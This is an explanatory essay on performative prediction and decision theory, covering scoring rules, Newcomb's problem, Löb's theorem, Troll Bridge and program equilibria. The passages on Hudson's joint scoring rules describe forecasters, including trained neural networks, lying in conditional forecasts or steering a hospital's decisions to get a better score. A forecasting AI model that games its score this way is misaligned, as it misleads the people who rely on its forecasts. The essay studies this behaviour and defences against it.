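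Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the forecast does affect the outcome, every such rule can give an incorrect forecast the best expected score, even if there is only one correct forecast and any change in the forecast causes a smaller change in the outcome probabilities. They also show that if the function relating forecasts to outcome probabilities is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities, each treated as a list of five numbers,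 averaged 0.100.

With only two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly the world reacts to a forecast, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to the resulting probability. But the stakes then have to vary enormously. For example, an expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability arbitrarily small.

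### Rewarding forecasters for being correct

One remedy is to choose the forecast while treating the world's reaction as fixed, and then repeat. The forum post *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* applies this idea to training a forecasting system. A stop-gradient prevents training from accounting for how the forecast changes the outcome, so the system has no incentive to make the world more predictable. If there are several correct forecasts, the one the system reaches depends on its starting forecast, as in the bank example, where the forecast ends up at 10% or 90%.

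Another remedy is to change the score. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model with audits. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the forecast's inaccuracy, leaving out the event's own uncertainty. In the worked example, the correct forecast of 0.6 would then have a loss of 0 and the announcement of 1 a loss of 0.04. Nobody observes the true probability p, but this loss can be estimated from repeated events. For two independent events that follow the same announcement t, with outcomes y₁ and y₂, the estimate is (t − y₁)(t − y₂), which averages to (t − p)². The method needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, so it can't score the forecast of a unique event.

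Forecasters can also make conditional forecasts, which give the probability of the outcome for each possible response. In the Covid example, the forecaster would predict many infections without distancing and few with it. Both parts remain correct after the forecast is published. But the forecaster may now have a reason to lie about a response so that people don't choose it.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, AAAI 2025) illustrates this with a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. No forecast for these patients is correct, because a forecast above 70% leads to a 20% risk and any other forecast leads to a 90% risk. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which leaves the patient without extra care.

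Suppose the hospital asks for conditional forecasts instead. An honest forecaster reports 90% without extra care and 20% with it, so the hospital provides the care and the expected squared error is 0.16. If the forecaster falsely reports 95% with extra care, the hospital withholds it. The forecaster is then scored only on its accurate forecast of 90%, for an expected squared error of 0.09. The lie improves its score, and nobody finds out because the hospital never provides the care.

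Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and scores each by how much more accurate it is than the others. With two forecasters, whatever one gains the other loses. For each possible action, the hospital relies on the most favorable forecast. If one forecaster reports 95% with extra care and the other honestly reports 20%, the hospital provides the care. The honest forecaster has an expected error of 0.16 and the dishonest one about 0.72, so the honest one scores higher. If both lie, their scores are equal, and either can do better by telling the truth. Neither gains by steering the hospital toward a more predictable outcome, since this would help the other equally.

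Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that action are correct. The proof assumes all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can provide the required incentives. Forecasts for actions not taken may be wrong, but Hudson shows that some randomness in choosing among acceptable actions can correct the forecasts for any action that has a chance of being taken.

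Hudson also trained neural networks in a small simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the networks learned to steer the decision maker toward predictable actions. Their forecasts for the chosen actions improved, but their average accuracy over all actions fell sharply after an initial rise. With competition, both kinds of accuracy increased and the decision maker got better results. Competition also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. These tests support the theory, but the proof does not cover forecasters who have different information from each other, as real forecasters often will.

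### What learning agents settle on

An agent that faces the same problem repeatedly can learn from its payoffs without working out what the predictor knows. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that estimate the value of each act from experience. They increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate, but still try the others occasionally. The environment can react to an agent's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each act, as well as to the act itself. A self-driving car faces something similar if other drivers learn that it is cautious and start cutting in front of it.

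In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not which act it will produce on a given occasion. If the agent takes one box with probability q, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability q. The opaque box holds 10 when full, and the other box always holds 5. The average payoffs are

- one box: 10q
- two boxes: 10q + 5
- the policy as a whole: 10q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 5q.

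Always taking one box gives the highest average payoff, 10. But whatever q is, the agent finds that taking both boxes yields 5 more, so it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the average payoff falls to 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's policy converges and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be ratifiable. If another act were better under the policy, the agent would eventually discover this and change its policy. At least one ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment's reaction varies continuously with the policy, as with the mixed acts that the man in Damascus could choose.

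However, the agent may never reach that policy. An agent that always gives most of its probability to the act that currently looks best can never settle on the even odds that ratifiability requires in Death in Damascus. In a version where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, dying in Damascus 0 and survival 10, the ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. By contrast, agents that choose more gradually reliably converged to this policy in simulations if they reduced their experimentation slowly enough.

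Some ratifiable policies repel learners, much as some fixed points repel beliefs in FixDT. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each act a third of the time. Learning pushes an agent near this policy away from it, and Bell and colleagues prove that a broad class of agents almost surely never settles. In simulations, agents played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose each act with the same probability as the agent, and losses were ten times as large as wins. The agents moved from one act to another in longer and longer cycles.

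These results depend on the predictor knowing the probability that the agent will choose each act, but not which act it will choose. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor instead forecasts each act with fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary learning task. With the standard payoffs and 99% accuracy, an agent that tried both acts would learn to take one box, because doing so earns far more on average.

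Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a different standard for learners, designed for agents with limited computing power. The agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an act and promises a reward. It also estimates the reward it will get. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

1. Its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run.
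2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of what it promised.

An auction can produce such an agent. In each round, each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that overestimate the reward lose their wealth, but every hypothesis gets a small regular allowance, so even an unsuccessful one can eventually bid again.

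Suppose the agent repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that always foresees its act. If a hypothesis recommends taking one box and predicts a reward of $1,000,000, its prediction is correct every time the agent tests it. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times, so the agent's own estimate must eventually stay at $1,000,000 or more. Since the agent's estimates can't be too high on average, it must actually earn that much. Taking both boxes never yields more than $1,000 with this predictor, so in the long run the agent takes one box almost every time.

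The standard doesn't consider what an act would have yielded if the agent had chosen it, so its verdicts generally agree with evidential decision theory. But the agent's advantage over Bell and colleagues' learner comes largely from the predictor. The guarantee applies when the agent does well every time it one-boxes. If the predictor knows only how likely the agent is to one-box, an agent that usually takes two boxes will usually find the opaque box empty when it takes one, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

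When two of these agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, they can learn to cooperate, even though each considers only its reward in the current round. They can also settle into almost any other pattern that gives each of them more than it could guarantee by defecting. Cooperation is therefore possible but not guaranteed, as with dependency equilibria.

A third approach is to evaluate whole policies instead of single acts. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues tested an agent that does this. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that cannot assign a probability to every possibility. The agent considers a set of possible probability assignments and chooses the policy with the best expected payoff under the least favorable one.

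In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The agent chooses from a range of policies that take one box with different probabilities q. A predictor with accuracy α, which ranges from 0.5 to 1, reads the policy and predicts one box with probability q(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average payoff is therefore

10[q(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − q).

The average payoff increases with q when the predictor's accuracy, α, is above 0.55 and decreases when it is below. At 90% accuracy, always taking one box averages $9 and always taking both averages $2. At 50%, the averages are $5 and $6. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took two boxes below the threshold and one box above it, and earned the highest possible average at each level of accuracy.

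Aryal and colleagues present this as an improvement on both causal and evidential decision theory. A causal reasoner would take both boxes even with a perfect predictor, so the test separates the new agent from causal decision theory. An evidential reasoner would switch to one box at the same accuracy as the new agent, 0.55, though Aryal and colleagues argue it would do so for the wrong reason. The test involved no learning, since the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. The test shows that an agent can find the best policy when it already knows how the predictor responds to each one. Bell and colleagues' learner had to discover the predictor's responses from its payoffs, and by comparing single acts it learned to take both boxes.

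## Predictors that reason about the agent's program

If the agent is a computer program and the predictor has a copy, the predictor doesn't need a record of the agent's past choices. It can run the copy, or try to prove what the output will be without running it, just as a mathematician can prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even without adding up every pair. The agent may also have its own program and the predictor's, and it can reason about both.

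### Supposing a different output

We write A() for the output of the agent's program. A deterministic program has only one output for a given input, and that output is a mathematical fact. If the program's output is "two boxes", the statement "A() is one box" is false in the same way as "34 + 42 = 77". An agent that compares its possible acts therefore has to suppose at least one mathematical falsehood. Demski and Garrabrant call such suppositions counterlogicals in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

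An agent could avoid them by taking the causal theorist's approach and supposing only that its hardware did something else, while its program and every copy of it stayed the same. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) objects that this makes two identical programs defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each treats the other's output as independent of its own. The paper would instead have the agent suppose, as in functional decision theory, that the program's output changes everywhere it runs.

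It is hard to say what else would change if the agent chose differently. An opponent might copy the agent's act only 80% of the time, or run the same procedure in another programming language. Conditional probability and logical implication do not help. If the agent is certain that it will take two boxes, its probabilities given one-boxing are undefined, because computing them means dividing zero by zero. Once the agent has proved that it won't take one box, it can also prove that taking one box would yield any amount, because a contradiction implies everything.

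Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a program that always outputs "low", where "high" yields a payoff of 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. An adviser that looks for an act provably leading to a payoff of 3 may recommend "medium", because the program provably never outputs "medium" and so "if it outputs medium, it gets 3" is provable.

Schwarz questions whether the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box, which is possible because such agents exist. This avoids the contradiction, but an agent that knows its own program must set that knowledge aside and still decide which other facts about itself and the predictor to keep.

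### Löb's theorem

Some agents choose by searching for proofs about what their acts would bring. The proofs usually use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is also strong enough to describe how programs run. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, concerns what such a system can prove about its own proofs:

If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P.

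In symbols, with □P for "P is provable", Löb's theorem is □(□P → P) → □P. It implies that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P, even though this statement means only that a proof of P can be trusted.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. As the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains, that theorem implies that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The same is true of any system that adds an axiom to it. The derivation is short:

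1. Suppose arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
2. Add "P is false" as an extra axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that arithmetic does not prove P.
3. If arithmetic does not prove P, adding "P is false" to it creates no contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is inconsistent. Adding "P is false" to arithmetic leads to a contradiction, which means that arithmetic proves P.

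A statement that would be true if a formal system could prove it is similar to a self-fulfilling prediction. By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove this conditional, it can also prove the statement.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. It knows its own program and knows that it gets whichever bill it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

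It seems that no such proof could exist. But let P be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get nothing". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. With enough time to search, the agent finds a proof and takes the five.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the ten. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
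4. P is therefore true if it is provable. Steps 1 to 3 use only the agent's program and the payoff rule, so arithmetic can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the ten because it has proved that taking it would bring nothing, and the proved statement is true only because the agent rejects the ten. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, because there is no false statement for the agent to find.

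The agent correctly predicts that it will take the five and get $5, and its own calculations give it no reason to change its mind. But the ten is actually worth $5 more regardless of what anyone has predicted, so taking the five is not ratifiable, and a program that took the ten would do better.

This example depends partly on the agent taking the ten by default. An agent that looked for any proofs about its acts, shortest first, would quickly prove that the five yields $5 and the ten yields $10. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows that searching in this order does not reliably protect against spurious proofs. If a long calculation has to run before the better act pays out, a valid proof has to work through the calculation, while a spurious proof doesn't have to and may therefore be shorter. If the calculation ended in a payoff of zero, the agent could even choose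 correctly because of a spurious proof.

If the agent is uncertain about its act, the probabilities are defined, but they may still not be sensible. In an example that Demski and Garrabrant discuss, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because a damaged agent would do other harmful things too. If this is why it goes left, it has confused the effects of going right with the effects of being damaged.

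The agent could instead occasionally try each act at random and learn from the results. This fails when someone else can predict its normal behavior. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. A rare random theft might benefit the agent, since the interviewer can't foresee it or may not think it worth punishing. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that steals routinely, and the agent can't learn this from a random theft.

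A better protection against spurious proofs is the chicken rule, which has the agent do any act that it proves it will not do. If its axioms are consistent, it can then never prove that it will reject an act, because the proof would make it do that act. One of Soares and Fallenstein's formal agents has the same protection built in. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and does the first act that provably leads to the current payoff. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with $10, proves that taking the ten yields $10, and takes it.

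### Troll Bridge

Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows that this protection can cause a different failure. An agent can cross a bridge or stay off it. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the troll does so only if Peano arithmetic, the system the agent uses for its proofs, is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

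| | Arithmetic is consistent | Arithmetic is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent crosses** | 10 | −10 |
| **Agent stays off** | 0 | 0 |

The agent does whichever act has the highest payoff it can prove. Let Q be the statement "if I cross, I get −10". The agent can prove Q in these steps:

1. Suppose the agent crosses, and suppose also that Q is provable.
2. The agent can prove that staying off pays 0. To cross, it must therefore also have a proof that crossing pays 10, or 0 if it breaks ties in favor of crossing.
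3. Arithmetic can check that the agent crosses by following its program. It then proves two different payoffs for the same act, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

The agent proves Q and stays off the bridge. This is understandable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would have blown up is strange, because crossing can't make arithmetic inconsistent.

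The post gives a version in which an agent can't take a small risk, even though it weighs probabilities and so should be able to. This agent assigns a probability of zero to anything it can disprove, follows the chicken rule, and otherwise maximizes evidential expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. A similar proof makes the agent certain that crossing would give it a utility of −10. Even if the explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit, the agent would give up the chance of getting 10, because it is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed.

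Experience may not help the agent either. The post describes a learning agent that crosses safely many times, then finds the proof and stops. An agent that learns from rewards without logical reasoning can avoid this if it starts out optimistic enough to keep crossing.

A commenter suggests that the reasoning is sane because, if the agent crossed, it would have proved that crossing was a good idea, and therefore that its own logic was consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. Demski replies that a chess player judging a move should work out what it leads to, without first assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player could reject a good move just because they would never make it.

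Demski compares the agent to an evidential reasoner who gives up something harmless because it is a symptom of a disease. The problem also resembles Egan's Psychopath Button. Suppose the agent treats the consistency of arithmetic as a fact it can't affect, and is 99% sure of it while it expects to stay off. Crossing is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so staying off is not ratifiable. If the agent instead supposes that it will cross, it is certain that arithmetic is inconsistent and values crossing at −10, so crossing is not ratifiable either. The agent correctly predicts that it will stay off, but never tests its prediction about the explosion. In the simplest version, a program that crossed without looking for proofs would get 10.

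Demski adds that the troll could be adapted to punish other kinds of program. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* used an earlier form of the problem against a proposal to judge false suppositions by the lengths of proofs. Dropping the chicken rule is not an easy solution, because it would bring back the spurious proofs.

### When the agent works out the prediction

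In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. *Example decision theory problem*, the post that introduced it to a wider audience, calls it "agent simulates predictor". In a comment on the post, Drescher credits Wei Dai and others with earlier examples based on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The agent runs the predictor's program to find out what is in the opaque box. It treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes, since this pays $1,000 more. The predictor is too slow to run the agent's program, but it can reason in general terms that the agent will work out the prediction and take both boxes whatever it finds. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

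Some commenters thought this description contradicted itself, because the prediction depends on what the agent will do, while the agent treats the prediction as independent of its act. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* shows that the description is coherent by giving exact programs for two cases. One side uses Peano arithmetic and can search proofs of any length. The other can search only proofs up to a fixed length, but it uses the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic proves only truths. The predictor fills the box only if it proves that the agent will take one box. The agent goes through the payoffs from best to worst, as Soares and Fallenstein's agent does.

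| Agent's proofs | Predictor's proofs | Agent's act | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory, limited length | Arithmetic, any length | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Arithmetic, any length | Set theory, limited length | Two boxes | $1,000 |

In the first case, the agent's search is limited, so a proof in arithmetic can follow it step by step and establish what the agent does. The agent uses set theory, in which it can prove that every theorem of arithmetic is true. It can therefore prove that the predictor will fill the box if and only if the agent takes one box. It cannot prove that taking both would pay $1,001,000, so the best payoff it can prove is $1,000,000, for taking one box.

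In the second case, the agent can trace the predictor's whole search. If the predictor had filled the box, the agent would prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and would take both. If the predictor had left it empty, the agent would prove that taking both pays $1,000, find nothing better, and again take both. The predictor can prove in a few steps that the agent takes both boxes either way.

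The prediction is correct in both cases. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act, as always in Newcomb's problem, so only the agent in the second case does the ratifiable act. A program that simply took one box would have done better in that case, getting $1,000,000.

Computing power alone doesn't explain the loss. One commenter points out that the losing agent's axioms do not establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so there may be a case for taking both boxes. The agent might avoid the loss by deciding before it runs the predictor's program. The predictor can follow the early, simple part of the agent's reasoning, so if the agent chooses one box at that stage, it can expect that box to be full. But it must then keep to its decision, even though it could still work out what the box holds and would gain $1,000 by taking both.

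### A game that the better predictor loses

In Newcomb's problem with a slow predictor, the weaker side predicts the stronger one. Vladimir Slepnev devised a game in which the stronger side predicts and still does worse. A human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing.

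The program can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows this and little else about the program, and reasons that if they write 9, the program will predict it and write 1. The human does so and gets $9, and the program writes 1 and gets $1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that a greater ability to predict can harm an agent.

The human acts like a Stackelberg leader, although neither player sees the other's number. Like the slow predictor, the human relies on a general fact about how the stronger side will respond. The stronger side then works out exactly what the weaker side has done and treats it as fixed.

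Both players predict each other correctly, and both acts are ratifiable, because writing 1 against a 9 pays $1 while any other number pays nothing, and writing 9 against a 1 pays the most. Both acts are also ratifiable when the players correctly predict 5 and 5, or any other pair that adds up to 10, so ratifiability does not determine how they divide the money.

Whether the program had a better policy depends on how people would respond to it. Suppose it always wrote 5. A human who foresaw this would write 5 too, and the program would get $5. A human who wrote 9 anyway would leave both players with nothing. If a share r of the people it met foresaw its policy and the rest wrote 9, the program would average 5r dollars, which is more than $1 only if r is above one-fifth. Predicting the human does not help the program unless the human can also predict the program.

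### Predictors that announce their forecasts

A predictor can gain further influence by announcing its prediction to the agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this influence depends on how the agent would respond to each possible announcement. If the agent would do the opposite of whatever it heard, no announcement could be correct, so an accurate predictor would have to stay silent. If the agent would act as predicted after any of several announcements, the predictor can choose the agent's action by choosing which of them to make.

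Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes is an example, since the agent can read the prediction from the contents. The predictor has to imagine what the agent would see, and might test its response to a full box or to an empty one. It puts in the million if the agent takes one box in the test. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* compares four policies. The "conformist" takes one box if it sees the million and two if it doesn't, and the "rebel" does the reverse. Their payoffs are:

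| | Predictor tests a full box | Predictor tests an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| **Always takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Always takes two boxes** | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Conformist** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| **Rebel** | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The conformist always fulfills the prediction, but the predictor decides whether it leaves with $1,000,000 or $1,000. The rebel always falsifies the prediction. For example, if the predictor tests the rebel with a full box, the rebel takes both boxes in the test, so the predictor leaves the real box empty, and the rebel then takes only that box.

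Once the agent can see the contents, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one and is the only ratifiable act. But always taking one box yields $1,000,000 under either test. If the two tests are equally likely, this policy does better than the conformist and rebel policies, which both average $500,500.

A message can influence an agent in the same way without directly stating a forecast. In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, a program that plays the stock market assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program finds out whether there is a scandal. She sends the program a message asking for $100 million if either there is no scandal and she predicts that it will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse. The message explains all this.

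An evidential reasoner pays when it gets the message, because paying is a sign that there is no scandal. It therefore gets the message in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and loses $100.2 million on average. A program that refuses gets the message only when there is a scandal and loses $0.6 million on average. The researcher's predictions are correct for both programs. Refusing is the better policy, and it is ratifiable because paying never prevents a scandal.

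### Choosing a policy before observing

In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, the ratifiable act goes against the best policy. A researcher has written a computer virus that will cost the program at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher would also lose money if the virus ran, so they release it only when confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is the only ratifiable act. But the best policy is to refuse, because the researcher would foresee the refusal and not release the virus.

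One remedy is to follow the policy that looked best before the agent observed anything, as Demski recommends in Bomb. This is a central idea of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Refusing can be the better policy here even if the researcher makes mistakes. If programs that would pay always face the virus, they lose $100 million each time. If the virus costs exactly $150 million, programs that refuse lose less on average as long as the researcher mistakenly releases it against fewer than two-thirds of them.

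Demski and Garrabrant show that such a policy can also protect a secret. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low and may show it to Bob, who reasons well about how she decides. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If Bob expects her always to hide her card, hiding a low card costs her 25 cents and showing it costs nothing. But if she shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card. On average, showing low cards costs her 50 cents, while always hiding her card costs 25 cents.

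An agent that chooses among policies can still go wrong if it evaluates them causally. Soares and Fallenstein change the virus case so that the researcher has copied the program's original code before the program has a chance to rewrite itself. A causal reasoner sees no benefit in a rewrite that makes it refuse, because it treats the copy's behavior as independent of its own. To see the benefit, the program has to suppose that it and the copy would both make the change. The theory therefore needs an account of logically false suppositions, which Soares and Fallenstein say nobody has fully worked out. The agent must also foresee every situation its policy has to cover, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent smaller than its environment will sometimes think of new possibilities.

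### Conditional oracles

Jessica Taylor's conditional oracles deal with the probabilities that come out as zero divided by zero. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A conditional oracle answers questions such as "given that the agent takes the ten, is the probability of a good result above one-half?" If the agent is certain to take the five, an ordinary oracle could give any answer without being wrong, so the agent might take the five because of a bad answer about the ten.

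Taylor noticed that this situation is unstable, because if the agent has even a one-in-a-million chance of taking the ten, the correct answer is that the ten pays $10. Taylor therefore requires the oracle's answers to be the limit of answers from slightly random oracles, which give the agent some chance of doing either act. With each of these random oracles, the agent favors the ten, so with the limiting oracle it takes the ten. The prediction is correct, the act is ratifiable and no policy does better. FixDT also uses self-confirming beliefs, but it doesn't require them to be limits of this kind.

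The method works less well when several choices depend on one another. Suppose one agent can end the game with a payoff of 0 or pass control to a second agent, which chooses between ½ and 1. Both agents want to maximize this shared payoff. Taylor found that the first agent may pass and the second may choose ½. In the slightly random versions, the first agent is more likely to end the game when the second chooses 1, so choosing 1 looks worse. In the limit, the first agent always passes, but the risk of getting 0 still keeps the second agent from choosing 1. The oracle is correct about both agents, yet choosing ½ is not ratifiable, and choosing 1 would be better for both.

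### Programs that read each other

Löb's theorem can also help agents. Suppose Ann and Bob each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's code. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

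One simple program, FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Two copies of FairBot might seem bound to defect, each waiting for proof about the other. But let P be the statement "both programs cooperate":

1. If P is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, given enough time to search.
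2. Each program then cooperates, so P is true.
3. Arithmetic can prove this, so by Löb's theorem P is provable, and both programs cooperate.

The proof has the same form as the one that made the agent take the five. A proof of cooperation makes the programs cooperate, just as a proof that the ten was worthless made the agent reject it. The two programs need not have identical code, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor that fills the box only if it can prove that the agent will one-box treats the agent in much the same way.

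FairBot never gets 0, provided its axioms prove only truths, because it cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it. No program can therefore get 5 against it, and submitting FairBot is a best response to FairBot, which makes that choice ratifiable. But if Ann could change her program's output after Bob's program had proved that hers would cooperate, defecting would raise her payoff from 3 to 5. Her program can't do this because the proof depends on its actual code, whereas a translucent player's change of mind might go unnoticed.

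Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Cooperation depends on both players choosing suitable programs. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 against a program that always defects.
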